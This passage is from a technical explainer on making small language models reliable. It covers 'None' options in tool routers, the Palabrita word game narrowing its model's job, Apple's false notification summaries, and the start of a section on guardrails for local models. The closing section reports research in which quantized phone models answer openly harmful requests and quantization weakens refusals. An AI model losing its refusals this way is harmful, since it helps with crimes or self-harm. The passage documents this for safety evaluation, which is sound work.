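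This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof that a mask cannot make a correct answer on the list less likely, because the probability of "None" did rise. The proof doesn't cover refusals worded differently, such as "No tool here fits, so None", which Lee's scoring accepted but the mask ruled out.

A restriction can also stop a model from calling tools at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found this in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* when a required reply format blocked the tokens that begin a tool call.

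Lee measured how much probability the mask removed from the first token of each one-line answer. This masked probability is 1 − *Z*, or 0.45 in the example. In an analysis added after the main results, it predicted the effect on declining above a breakpoint of about 0.48 (uncertainty range 0.32 to 0.52), but hardly at all below it.

A breakpoint near one half is plausible when the software always picks the most probable token, because the mask is likely to block that token once the blocked tokens hold about half of the probability.

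A developer still shouldn't treat 0.48 as a safety limit. Lee looked at refusals that had been correct in both languages. Where the mask removed a third or more of the probability, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost at least 80 percent of the English refusals, although these groups contained few requests. The smallest model showed no clear relationship between masked probability and lost refusals. A high masked probability also made repairs more likely in two of the three models. A high value mainly indicates that the list may change the answer, for better or worse.

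The 1.7-billion-parameter model also lost 14 percent of its correct English refusals where the mask seemed to remove less than 3 percent. This is odd because a mask should rarely change an answer whose first token it allows. One possible cause is that Lee's measurement treated "None" as allowed with or without a leading space, while the decoding software may have accepted only one version. If so, the software caused part of the loss, rather than the list.

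By the same reasoning, Lee expected more lost refusals in Korean, where the mask removed more probability from every model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it removed an average of 63 percent in Korean and 39 percent in English. But on the requests that a model had declined correctly in both languages, the smallest and largest models lost fewer refusals in Korean than in English, and the middle one showed no clear difference.

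Masked probability is also a poor warning sign in an ordinary chat setup. Lee's main experiment used prompts that ended with "tool:", so the next token was the answer. In a chat, the models tended to repeat "tool:" first, which the mask also blocked. The median masked probability then ranged from 85 to 100 percent. An alarm set at 48 percent would have gone off for most requests, including many where the model was about to write "None".

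### Requests that almost fit

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on the same MetaTool requests, comparing free answers with answers limited to a list of the tool names and "None". The test shows that the effect of the list can vary by model.

| Model | Declined correctly: free | Limited to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 83.6% | 60.9% |
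| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.5% | 66.2% |

The models that declined well lost accuracy or stayed the same, and those that declined badly gained, which matches the pattern in Lee's 16 models. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one small model applies to another of similar size.

The choice of test requests matters at least as much. Many tests pair each request with a random tool to create requests that no available tool can handle, which makes declining too easy. Liu and colleagues built harder cases. In one, a user asks whether a *Spider-Man* game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. It is the wrong tool, but it takes a game title and a region, and the request contains both.

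Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters called a randomly chosen tool at most 0.16 percent of the time. They called a wrong tool 10.5 to 41.9 percent of the time when its arguments matched the details in the request. Adding more matching arguments raised the rate to as much as 90.4 percent. When Liu and colleagues replaced one argument so that it no longer matched, calls fell by 58 percent for one model and 83 percent for another.

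The models seem to decide whether to call a tool partly by whether they can fill in its arguments. This makes the refund example especially worrying, because a refund and a transfer both involve an amount and an account.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar weakness. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93 to 100 percent of lists filled with random wrong choices. When the wrong choices were the ones written for the question, they chose it for 79 to 88 percent of general knowledge questions and only 7 to 37 percent of European human rights cases.

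On MetaTool lists with no correct choice and no "none of the above" option, the models' average confidence was still between 74 and 87 percent. Low confidence would therefore have been an unreliable way to detect that no choice was correct.

One model's results also differ greatly between tasks. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters declined correctly for 78.3 percent of the MetaTool requests. On factual questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), it chose "None of the Above" only 3.2 percent of the time when that was the correct answer, and usually chose a well-known name instead.

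Larger models make these mistakes too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that, on a standard test with irrelevant tools, leading models made an unnecessary call in 19.8 percent of cases on average, and the error rate for open models reached 37.5 percent.

### Designing and testing the "None" option

Every router's list should include a way to decline, and the code should connect that option to a useful fallback. This matters for safety as well as accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that models refuse harmful requests less often when the options don't include a refusal, and that adding one helps some models much more than others.

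Sometimes a tool fits but the request leaves out a detail, such as the date of a booking. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) therefore treats asking a follow-up question as a separate choice from calling a tool or saying that none can help. A router that can only output a tool name or "None" has to guess the detail or decline the request.

Developers also need to test the "None" option on requests that fit no tool. They can easily copy MetaTool's method by taking real requests that the router handles, removing the right tool from the list, and checking whether the router answers "None". They should leave similar tools on the list to include near misses, such as keeping the transfer tool when they remove the refund tool. The test should use the same mask, stop rule and prompt as the finished product, and cover each language its users write in.

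Such a test doesn't find every impossible request. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that a task may turn out to be impossible only after the assistant starts using its tools. For example, the booking tool may fit the request but then report that the restaurant is closed. In that case, the code around the router has to stop the task.

The share of correct refusals is informative only alongside the share of correct tool choices, because a router that always answers "None" would score 100 percent on refusals and 0 on tool choices. In Lee, Song and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1-nano declined correctly 99.0 percent of the time but found the right tool for only 53.1 percent of requests that described a user's situation. Ministral-8B declined correctly only 42.5 percent of the time but found the right tool for 81.2 percent of those requests.

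*ToolFailBench* (2026) keeps these abilities apart by scoring 750 tasks that need a tool separately from 250 that don't.

An average can hide a serious failure when most of the test requests have a suitable tool. *ADAPT* (Srun, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of a different kind of router. This router uses a model to score how well a request matches each service's description, then compares the highest score with the median. If the gap is large, the request goes to the highest-scoring service; otherwise, the router declines and sends it to a general service.

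This approach needs no "None" option, but the developer has to decide how large the gap must be. Srun and colleagues set the threshold using 100 requests that fitted no service, so that about 90 percent of them fell below it. With more services, however, there is a greater chance that one of them gets a high score by accident. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of services, *K*, and they used the formula

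threshold = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln *K*,

where the two constants depend on the scoring model.

The next table shows what happened when a scoring model with 4 billion parameters kept a threshold set for 3 services after the number of services grew to 14.

| With 14 services | Threshold set for 3 services | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Right service chosen | 82.6% | 81.5% |
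| Declined correctly | 46.3% | 80.7% |

With the old threshold, the router sent more than half of the unrelated requests to a specialist service. Overall accuracy was only about 5 points lower than with the adjusted threshold, because 1,400 of the 1,700 test requests had a suitable service.

Srun and colleagues also tested language models that could answer "-1" to decline. With 14 services, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 26 percent of the unrelated requests. Developers should therefore repeat the test for declining whenever they add a tool, even if the router still chooses well among the old ones.

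Clearer tool names may help a router both select tools and decline correctly. Lee, Song and colleagues asked each model to suggest names for a tool from its description, then gave the tool the name most typical of the suggestions. Figlet, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, became `ascii_converter`. With the new names and a list, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of correct declining rose from 60.9 to 74.5 percent, while its tool selection changed little. With the new names, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of correct declining fell from 72.3 to 65.5 percent.

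## How the word game Palabrita narrowed its model's job

Besides restricting a model's output, developers can give the model a smaller task. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes doing this several times in five days while building Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android. At first, a small model on the phone wrote whole puzzles, including the secret word. By the end, it wrote only three hints about a word from a prepared list, and the game used fixed hints if the model failed.

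Palabrita works like Wordle. The player has six attempts to guess a hidden word, and colors show which letters of each guess are right and which are in the wrong place. The game also offers hints in Portuguese, English or Spanish.

### Two models and a five-day sprint

Oliveira wanted a game that worked offline and kept players' data on their phones. The finished version offers two models. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters by Oliveira's count, is a 2.6-gigabyte download and needs a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3 0.6B has about 600 million parameters, takes up 614 megabytes and needs 2 gigabytes of memory.

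On a Pixel 7 Pro, a Google phone from 2022, Gemma processed about 400 prompt tokens per second and generated about 30. Gemma took about 10 seconds to load, compared with 5 for Qwen.

| Day | What the model had to write | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A word, its category, a difficulty from 1 to 5, and five hints | First version |
| 2 | The same | More tolerant parser, retries that state the error, chat sessions |
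| 3 | A word and three hints | No category or difficulty, one word length per level |
| 4 | The same | Stricter prompt, repairs to background generation |
| 5 | Three hints about a given word | Curated word lists, fixed fallback hints |

The project's public history of 204 code changes, about 90 of them related to AI, shows when Oliveira made each change and why. The failure rates are much less certain because they are estimates from one developer's tests, mostly on one phone, and the prompt, parser and task kept changing during testing. Errors probably did fall a lot, but the figures can't show how much each change contributed.

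### Replies the game couldn't read

The game needed replies in JSON, but the model wrapped most early ones in a code fence, the punctuation that marks a block of code in many online documents. The game's parser, the code that reads the replies, could not handle the fences. After Oliveira added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt, the share of fenced replies fell to about 20 to 30 percent.

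The models also translated the names of the JSON fields. When the prompt asked for Portuguese, `hints` might become `dicas`, which the game didn't recognize. In fewer than 5 percent of replies, a damaged character made the JSON unreadable.

Oliveira dealt with the remaining errors by making the parser more tolerant. It removes damaged characters and code fences, then tries to parse the JSON normally. If that fails, it looks for JSON embedded in other text. If that fails too, it ignores the field names and guesses what each value means from its type. In a puzzle, a list of strings must be the hints, a whole number must be the difficulty, and the first short string is probably the word. With Qwen, about 15 to 20 percent of successful parses needed this last step.

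The model still makes formatting errors, but the parser keeps many of them from affecting the player. The parser can also guess wrong. If the model wrote the category before the word, the parser could take "animal" as the secret word, and the player could see hints about a cat.

Oliveira suggests that software for running models should offer constrained decoding, which would prevent these format errors. Palabrita used Google's LiteRT-LM, which already had this feature for C++ programs. Google's *LiteRT-LM Cross-Platform C++ API* explains how to enforce a JSON schema, a text pattern or a grammar. But Palabrita is written in Kotlin, and Google's guide for Kotlin, *Get Started with LiteRT-LM on Android*, shows no equivalent. Constrained decoding would also have needed testing, since the calendar assistant's answers became much worse when software enforced their format.

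### Words of the wrong length

The most serious failures were puzzles that broke the game's rules. When asked for a five-letter word, a model returned "ventana" (Spanish for "window"), which has seven letters. Models also invented words, repeated earlier ones or chose words from the wrong language. One hint for "gato" ("cat") contained the answer, "A gato is a common pet".

The word had the wrong length in 30 to 50 percent of early puzzles. Oliveira first told the model to count the letters carefully, then added an example: "estufa" (a greenhouse or stove) has six letters and "would be REJECTED". Oliveira found that the example worked better than the general instruction and that writing "CRITICAL" before a rule also helped. The error rate fell to about 10 to 15 percent.

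The example may also have caused some errors. It is fixed text in the published prompt, but the game's third level requires six-letter words, so at that level the prompt would label a word of the right length as wrong.

Other research supports Oliveira's view that small models are bad at counting letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter appeared in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three, and the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier could often recover the right count from the models' internal values, but the later layers reduced the probability of that answer.

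*CharBench* (2025) found that how often a letter appears in a word explains counting errors better than how the word is split into tokens. Many people blame the tokens for such mistakes, because a model receives "ventana" as one or more chunks rather than as seven letters. Neither study tested the separate task of choosing a word of a given length, but both suggest that an instruction to count carefully won't make a small model reliable.

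Ordinary code can count letters reliably, so the game could reject a word of the wrong length before the player saw it. It then told the model what was wrong, for example that the word had seven letters instead of five, and asked for a different one. Oliveira got better results with this message than by repeating the request. The model often suggested a rejected word again, so Oliveira listed the rejected words in the prompt. These repeats also meant that the attempts were not independent. If they had been, and each had failed 15 percent of the time, three in a row would have failed only about 0.3 percent of the time.

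Checking that a word exists is harder because the code needs a list of real words. A game that has such a list can pick a word from it instead. Oliveira did this on the fifth day, and word errors fell to zero. The code now chooses a word of the right length and language, skipping those already used. A script checks the lists for duplicates, encoding errors and missing word lengths.

Without a word list, a mask could have enforced the word's length but couldn't have ensured that the word was real. For example, a mask that allowed exactly five letters might cut "gatito" (kitten) down to "gatit".

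### Repetition, waiting and differences between models

The third kind of failure appeared when the model wrote several puzzles in one chat session. The hints became repetitive and less relevant after about three puzzles with Qwen and five to seven with Gemma. Oliveira noticed this in about 15 informal test sessions and attributes it to limited memory for the conversation, typically 4,096 tokens on a phone. Three short puzzles would probably not fill that. Another possible cause is that the model imitated its earlier replies, which were still in the prompt.

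Starting a new session solves the problem in either case, but it also deletes the messages about rejected words. Oliveira first started a new session after every three puzzles, then changed this to five because the game generated puzzles in batches of 5 or 10, so with Qwen the fourth and fifth puzzles could still be repetitive. Once the model only wrote hints, the game could send each word as a separate request, and the model had no earlier replies to copy.

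The fourth problem was speed. Qwen took 15 to 30 seconds to generate a full puzzle, and the game needed seven before a new player could start. Players waited one to three minutes while the progress bar stayed at zero and then jumped to the end. Oliveira moved this work to WorkManager, Android's system for background jobs, and then had to fix seven bugs in a day. In one, the game reported success before it had generated anything, because WorkManager was still returning the previous job's result. Oliveira finally replaced WorkManager with simpler code.

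The fifth problem was that models behaved differently, so each needed its own tests and prompt adjustments. Oliveira considered seven models but ran only three, because the others were downloads of 1.6 to 3.9 gigabytes. After less than eight hours, Oliveira replaced a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters with Qwen, whose file was about half the size. Supporting only two models reduced the testing and prompt adjustment needed.

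| Failure | Main remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies | Stricter prompt, tolerant parser | Fewer format errors, and the parser repairs many of the rest |
| Words of the wrong length | Stricter prompt | Down from 30–50% to about 10–15% |
| Wrong, invented or repeated words | Curated word lists | None left |
| Hints in the wrong language | Full language name, repeated in the prompt | Fewer errors |
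| Repetitive hints | New chat sessions | Less repetition |
| Long waits | Less text to generate | Shorter waits, but loading still takes 5 to 10 seconds |
| Differences between models | Support for only two models | Less testing |

The word lists eliminated errors in word choice because the model no longer chose the words. They didn't prevent errors in the hints, where the model can still use English for someone playing in Portuguese or include the secret word. If the secret word is "gato" (cat), code can search the hint for it, but an exact match will miss "gatinho" (kitten), which also gives the answer away.

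None of the five failure types covers a fluent hint that is false. If a hint for "gato" says that the animal lays eggs, the parser will accept it, and the fixed hints won't replace it. The player may then waste several guesses on birds.

### Why fewer fields fail less often

Oliveira uses a simple formula to explain why removing fields helped. If each of *n* fields has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors in different fields are independent, the probability that the whole puzzle is right is

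(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 20 percent chance of getting each field wrong, it will get five fields all correct 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵) and two fields both correct 64 percent of the time (0.8²). Oliveira's example uses a 15 percent error rate, which gives 32 percent for seven fields and 72 percent for two.

The formula also helps explain the long waits. If the game discards every faulty puzzle and tries again, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate. In the first example, that is about 3 attempts with five fields and 1.6 with two.

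Real errors are rarely independent. If the model misunderstands which language to use, the word and all the hints may be wrong together. If all five fields were always right or wrong together, the puzzle would be right 80 percent of the time, and removing fields wouldn't help. If two errors never occurred in the same puzzle, every puzzle would contain exactly one error, and none would be right. Palabrita's errors were probably somewhere between independent and completely overlapping, so the formula likely exaggerates the benefit of removing fields.

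It also assumes that all fields are equally difficult. Suppose the word is wrong 40 percent of the time and each of four other fields only 5 percent. (The numbers are invented, but 40 percent is within Oliveira's early range for word length.)

| Fields the model writes | Whole output right |
|---|---|
| The word and four easier fields | 49% |
| The word and one easier field | 57% |
| Four easier fields, without the word | 81% |

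Removing only the word gains 32 percentage points, compared with 8 for removing three easy fields. This fits Oliveira's experience that the word lists improved reliability more than any other change. A developer should therefore measure each field's error rate before deciding which to remove.

An error also matters only if it affects the game. Palabrita checked the category but never showed it to players, so a puzzle with a good word and good hints could fail over an error in that field.

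### What the player lost

Oliveira kept three of the eight planned features in reduced form and cut the other five. Some of these cuts did not make the game worse for the player. Nobody would miss the category, and the fourth and fifth hints were often repetitive, ungrammatical or so specific that they gave away the word. The model's difficulty ratings were often arbitrary, so Oliveira used word length instead. Word length is a crude measure, because a rare four-letter word can be harder to guess than a common six-letter one, but it is consistent.

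With curated lists, the game can run out of words. The Italian list, which Oliveira added later, has 446 words, so someone who solves ten puzzles a day would finish it in about six weeks. A model could provide more words, but in practice it repeated words and made some up.

Oliveira also removed the chat with the model that followed each round. It worked, but it made the program more complicated and had no clear value in a word game. This was the developer's judgment, not a result from tests with players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, argues that claims about players' experience require an evaluation of the whole system, but Oliveira's case study is about engineering.

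The player loses the most when the model fails completely. The fixed hints describe the word as something people know and as something found in everyday life, and they give its number of letters. The first two fit almost any word on the list, and the player already knows the length. The game remains playable, as Oliveira says, but only because players can solve this kind of puzzle without hints.

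Google recommends a similar safeguard for Gemini Nano, the model built into some Android phones. Google's *Generate structured output* warns that the values the model generates may break the developer's limits, and suggests trying again or showing a default. In Palabrita, a default keeps the game running but doesn't help the player as a good hint would.

### Whether the hints still need a model

Oliveira concludes that the most reliable feature is the one in which the model "does the least". Taken to its extreme, this advice would remove the model, so a developer also has to ask what the model's remaining work contributes. Oliveira argues that code should handle facts and rules while the model does creative work, such as writing hints.

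But creative work doesn't have to happen on the player's phone. Palabrita's final prompt contains only the language, the rules for hints and a word from a known list, with nothing about the player or their guesses. Oliveira could therefore generate every hint in advance with a larger model, have people check them, and include them in the game as approved text.

For the 446 Italian words, this would mean 1,338 hints. At 20 tokens each, they would cost about 80 cents to generate at the highest price Oliveira quotes for a cloud model, $30 per million output tokens. One person could check them in a working day at one word per minute. The text would take roughly 80 kilobytes, compared with 614 megabytes for the smaller model, and would appear instantly. The game would still work offline and keep all data on the phone.

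The local model does have advantages. It can write new hints when a word comes up again, and Oliveira could add Italian with only a word list. But the published code has fixed hints only in Portuguese, Spanish and English, so someone playing in Italian would apparently get English hints if the model failed.

For the game as Oliveira describes it, prewritten hints would probably be better. A local model would be more useful if the hints responded to the player's guesses, since nobody could write a hint in advance for every possible sequence of guesses. For example, if someone had guessed three farm animals, the hint could suggest thinking of one that lives indoors.

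*High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) tests a small model in a role-playing game built around battles over reputation. It fine-tunes the model for narrow tasks, which Oliveira did not try, and has it regenerate each text until the result is good enough. In these tests, a separate language model judged the quality. How a game could do this on the player's own device is still an open question, and Palabrita would face the same problem with unchecked hints.

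## Free text from a phone model in Apple's notification summaries

A false hint in Palabrita wastes one of the player's guesses. A phone model of similar size made more serious mistakes in late 2024, after Apple began using it to summarize the alerts that apps show on a locked screen. Some of its summaries contained false news that seemed to come from the BBC or The New York Times.

### False news under the BBC's name

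Notification summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools. When one app sends several alerts, the phone combines them into a single notification, and the model rewrites each alert in a few words. The BBC reported in December 2024 that one notification from its news app included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a US insurance executive, had not shot himself. The notification's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

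| False item | What the publisher had reported |
|---|---|
| Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrested | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |
| Luigi Mangione shoots himself | Mangione, a suspect in a shooting, had an angry outburst outside court |
| Luke Littler won the world darts championship | Littler had won the semifinal |
| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Apparently a story about a different player, who is Brazilian |

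The last two appeared within hours of each other on January 3, 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. These examples don't show how often the model was wrong, because people shared them for their errors and nobody has published a count of the correct summaries.

The BBC complained to Apple in December. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reports that Apple first responded on January 6 by promising an update that would make clearer when a notification was a summary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users", according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*.

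In a longer statement reproduced by Android Authority, Apple said that users opted in, that an icon marked each summary, and that the original was "a quick tap away". But MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reports that summaries were on by default. Both could be true if users opted in to Apple Intelligence as a whole and that turned the summaries on.

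On January 16 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps and put their text in italics.

### How news summaries returned

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. Users could now switch them on or off separately for news apps. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple said it had improved the summaries, put them in italics and labeled them as its own. Anyone who switched them on for news saw a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

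The label is the more useful of these changes because it appears with every summary. The red warning appears only during setup, as iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* points out. Its advice to verify the information defeats the purpose of a summary, because anyone who follows it has to open every alert. Odd news summaries still appeared in the test version, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

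By late 2026 Apple had moved on to iOS 27 and a third generation of models. Apple describes two that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6 percent of prompts and the predecessor's on 23.3 percent. This is good evidence of general improvement, but Apple's announcement gives no results for notification summaries. Courier, a vendor of notification software, lists these summaries among the tasks that still run on the phone. In *All Apple Intelligence Features Coming In iOS 27*, BGR expected most Apple Intelligence features to remain in beta, Apple's label for unfinished software, even after iOS 27's release.

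### A model trained to summarize

Apple had trained its model specifically for this task. The model version in use at the time of the false reports had about 3 billion parameters (Apple, 2024). Apple stored them at an average of 3.7 bits each, so they took up about 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at 16 bits.

Apple added separate adapters for summarizing emails, messages and notifications. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that the phone loads for one task. Apple trained the adapters on summaries written by larger models on its servers, after software filtered out the bad ones.

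Apple then had people grade 750 summaries of each kind, including summaries of several documents at once. It found that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Reporting an arrest warrant as an arrest is an error of this kind. But a test of this size, like Woebot's, can easily miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 summaries. That mistake would appear about 1,000 times in every million summaries on customers' phones.

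The next generation's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a model compressed further, to 2 bits per parameter. Apple trained it with simulated quantization to limit the loss of quality. The report lists summarization, short dialogue and extracting names among the model's strengths, but says it "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

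This distinction is less clear for news alerts. Summarizing them is within the model's purpose, but their writers assume that readers know a good deal about the world. Someone who knows that Nadal is Spanish would notice that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" is wrong.

### Why a valid structure wouldn't have helped

In 2025 Apple gave app developers access to its on-device model, along with a form of constrained decoding it calls guided generation. The developer defines a data structure in Swift, Apple's programming language, and marks it for the model to fill in. Apple's software translates the definition into a schema and adds it to the prompt. Apple has trained the model to tend to follow such schemas, and a mask ensures that it does. The software then turns the output into Swift values that the app can use directly, so the app doesn't need a tolerant parser like Palabrita's.

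None of these steps compares the content with the facts. If Apple had required a structure for news summaries, the model could have produced this:

`{"source": "BBC News", "person": "Luigi Mangione", "event": "shoots himself"}`

Every field is present and has the right type, but that does not make the result true. Limiting `event` to a short list, such as "court hearing", "injury" and "death", would not either, because the model could still choose "injury".

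A required format for the summary could help in a smaller way. If each item had to include the number of the alert it summarized, tapping the item could open the original alert, and the software would detect any alert the model had skipped.

Instructions are an even weaker safeguard. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a prompt from Apple's files that included the sentence "Do not make up factual information." Such an instruction adds little, because a model that could reliably follow it would rarely make up information without it.

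### Three narrower ways to show the news

Nobody can approve a summary of an event before it happens, the way a bank can write answers before customers ask their questions. Combining alerts makes advance approval even harder, because if a publisher sends 30 alerts in a day, a phone could receive any of 4,060 different groups of three. The publisher's editors could still write a short version of each alert for the phone to display side by side, but this wouldn't work for messages from friends.

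Apple could also have given the model less to do, or removed it. The next table shows how three such designs would handle the BBC's alert about Mangione, which began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court".

| Design | What the phone might show | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Original headline, cut to fit | "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry…" | The end of each long headline |
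| Count by app | "3 alerts from BBC News" | All the news |
| One phrase copied from each alert | "Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" | Any rewording or combining of alerts |

Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, argues for the first design. Headlines are already short versions of articles, so a phone with room for three lines can show the beginnings of three headlines. This needs no model and keeps the publisher's wording. It can still mislead when an important detail comes last. For example, "Minister resigns, according to report later withdrawn" would be false if the phone showed only the first two words.

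A count of alerts is almost impossible to get wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to open the app. Three alerts could be about a nearby earthquake or a darts match. Sorting them into topics such as "sport" and "emergency" would make the count more useful, but a model doing the sorting could choose the wrong topic.

Extraction, or copying phrases word for word, still lets the model choose which phrase to show. The model could give the positions of the phrase's first and last words, and ordinary code would copy the phrase. Alternatively, a mask could allow only tokens that continue a phrase in the alert. The response set differs for each alert, but it is small. The BBC's alert has 19 words, so it contains 190 unbroken phrases (19 × 20 ÷ 2). "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" is not among them, because the alert doesn't contain the word "shoots".

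The phrase has to be unbroken. If the model could skip words, it could drop "shooting suspect" and produce "CEO Luigi Mangione", which calls the suspect an executive. Even an unbroken phrase can be false. The model could copy the first five words of a headline such as "Littler wins PDC World Championship semi-final" and repeat the darts error of reporting that he had won the championship. And if phrases could start in the middle of a word, "anti-vaccine lawyer" might become "vaccine lawyer". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* found this mistake in one of Apple's summaries.

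Choosing what to copy can also introduce bias. AI Forensics' audit of Apple's model, *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), had the model summarize 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time for White people, 64 percent for Black people and more than 80 percent for Hispanic or Asian people. A model restricted to extraction could show the same pattern even if it copied every word correctly.

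Extraction works worst for conversations. Suppose three messages read "Still on for 7?", "Can we do 8?" and "Sure, see you at Rosa's". The useful summary is "Dinner at 8 at Rosa's", but no message contains it. In *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That’s not enough*, Snell (2025) therefore suggests treating related messages differently from unrelated headlines. Apple could have kept free-text summaries for group chats and used original headlines for news. Chat summaries would still contain mistakes, but readers usually know the people involved and can spot an implausible claim.

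### What probably caused the errors

The best-supported cause concerns how readers interpreted the summaries, not how the model wrote them. The phone displayed Apple's text beside the publisher's logo, which gave the errors the publisher's credibility. Daring Fireball (2025) argues that even people who knew about the feature could reasonably mistake a false summary for the BBC's own reporting, since few would recognize the small icon that marked summaries.

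A larger model might well have understood the alerts better, but nobody has published a test of one on the same alerts. AI Forensics also tested Apple's model on 900 ambiguous social situations, and the model invented a connection that the text didn't support in 15 percent of them. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, did so in 6 percent. Small size alone therefore can't explain Apple's result, and training or compression may matter too.

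This comparison has two limits. AppleInsider notes that the test texts were deliberately ambiguous, unlike most news alerts. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, AI Forensics reached the model through Apple's tools for app developers, so it may not have tested the adapter that the phone uses for notifications.

Missing context is another possible cause. Snell proposes that the phone summarize the full article instead of the headline, which is already a human-written summary. The full text would probably have helped with Littler, since the article would have mentioned the coming final. It seems less necessary for Mangione, because nothing in the alert was about him shooting himself, so the model had enough information to avoid the mistake. The model may have misparsed the headline, since "CEO shooting suspect" could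 also mean that an executive was shooting a suspect, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear whether combining alerts did any harm. All four false items appeared in combined notifications, but the feature is designed to combine alerts, so we would expect that either way. The "Netanyahu arrested" error could have come from a single alert. The Nadal item looks more like a mixture of two stories, though the BBC didn't establish where the name came from. Apple could settle much of this by having models of different sizes summarize the same alerts, first one at a time and then in groups.

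### Errors that only the phone's owner could see

The BBC did not know how its alerts appeared to readers. Each phone combined whichever alerts had arrived, so most summaries were probably unique, and only the phone's owner could see them. The errors became known through screenshots. A ProPublica journalist posted the screenshot about Netanyahu on social media, and the BBC could not verify it independently.

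Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but Apple did not say how many did. Reporting depends on people recognizing an error, and someone who believes that Mangione shot himself has no reason to report it. The BBC couldn't send a correction to the people affected because it couldn't tell who they were. If Apple had generated the summaries on a server and kept a log, it could have searched for the false sentence and found every phone that received it. But Apple would then have held a record of people's private notifications.

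Apple could have found many errors in news summaries without that record, because news alerts are public. It could have subscribed test phones to major news apps and compared each summary with the original alerts. The BBC could have done the same with a few phones. Such a test would miss errors in summaries of private messages, because only the people who wrote or received those messages can see the originals.

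The correction also took time to reach users. About five weeks after the BBC's first report, Apple disabled news summaries in a developer test version of iOS 18.3 and planned to extend the change to everyone later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Until then, other users had to turn off the summaries themselves or keep checking them against the original alerts.

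## Checks around a freely generating local model in SAFESHIELD

Some tasks, such as summarizing tomorrow's news, can't rely on responses written in advance. For these, a developer can let the model write freely and add guardrails, which are checks that block some requests before they reach the model and some replies before they reach the user. Zhou and colleagues built SAFESHIELD, a system of such checks for small models that run locally. It made harmful replies much rarer, but it also rejected about one in ten harmless requests and was poor at detecting false statements.

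### Phone models that answer harmful questions

Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes or self-harm. A model running on someone's phone lacks a hosted service's filters, so this training may be its only safeguard.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven quantized models with 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters on phones, using 170 harmful requests from two public collections. Three of the models gave unsafe replies more than 80 percent of the time, even though the requests were openly harmful and not written to trick the model.

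Nakka and colleagues blame quantization, but they didn't test the original models, which may have answered just as often. Differences between models can be larger than the effect of compressing them. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests, and the two that refused least had not been trained to follow instructions. Storing the parameters at 4 bits lowered one model's refusal rate from 37.3 to 30.7 percent and slightly raised another's.

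Quantization can still seriously weaken a model's refusals in ways that tests of answer quality miss. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The effect depended on the format. With Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

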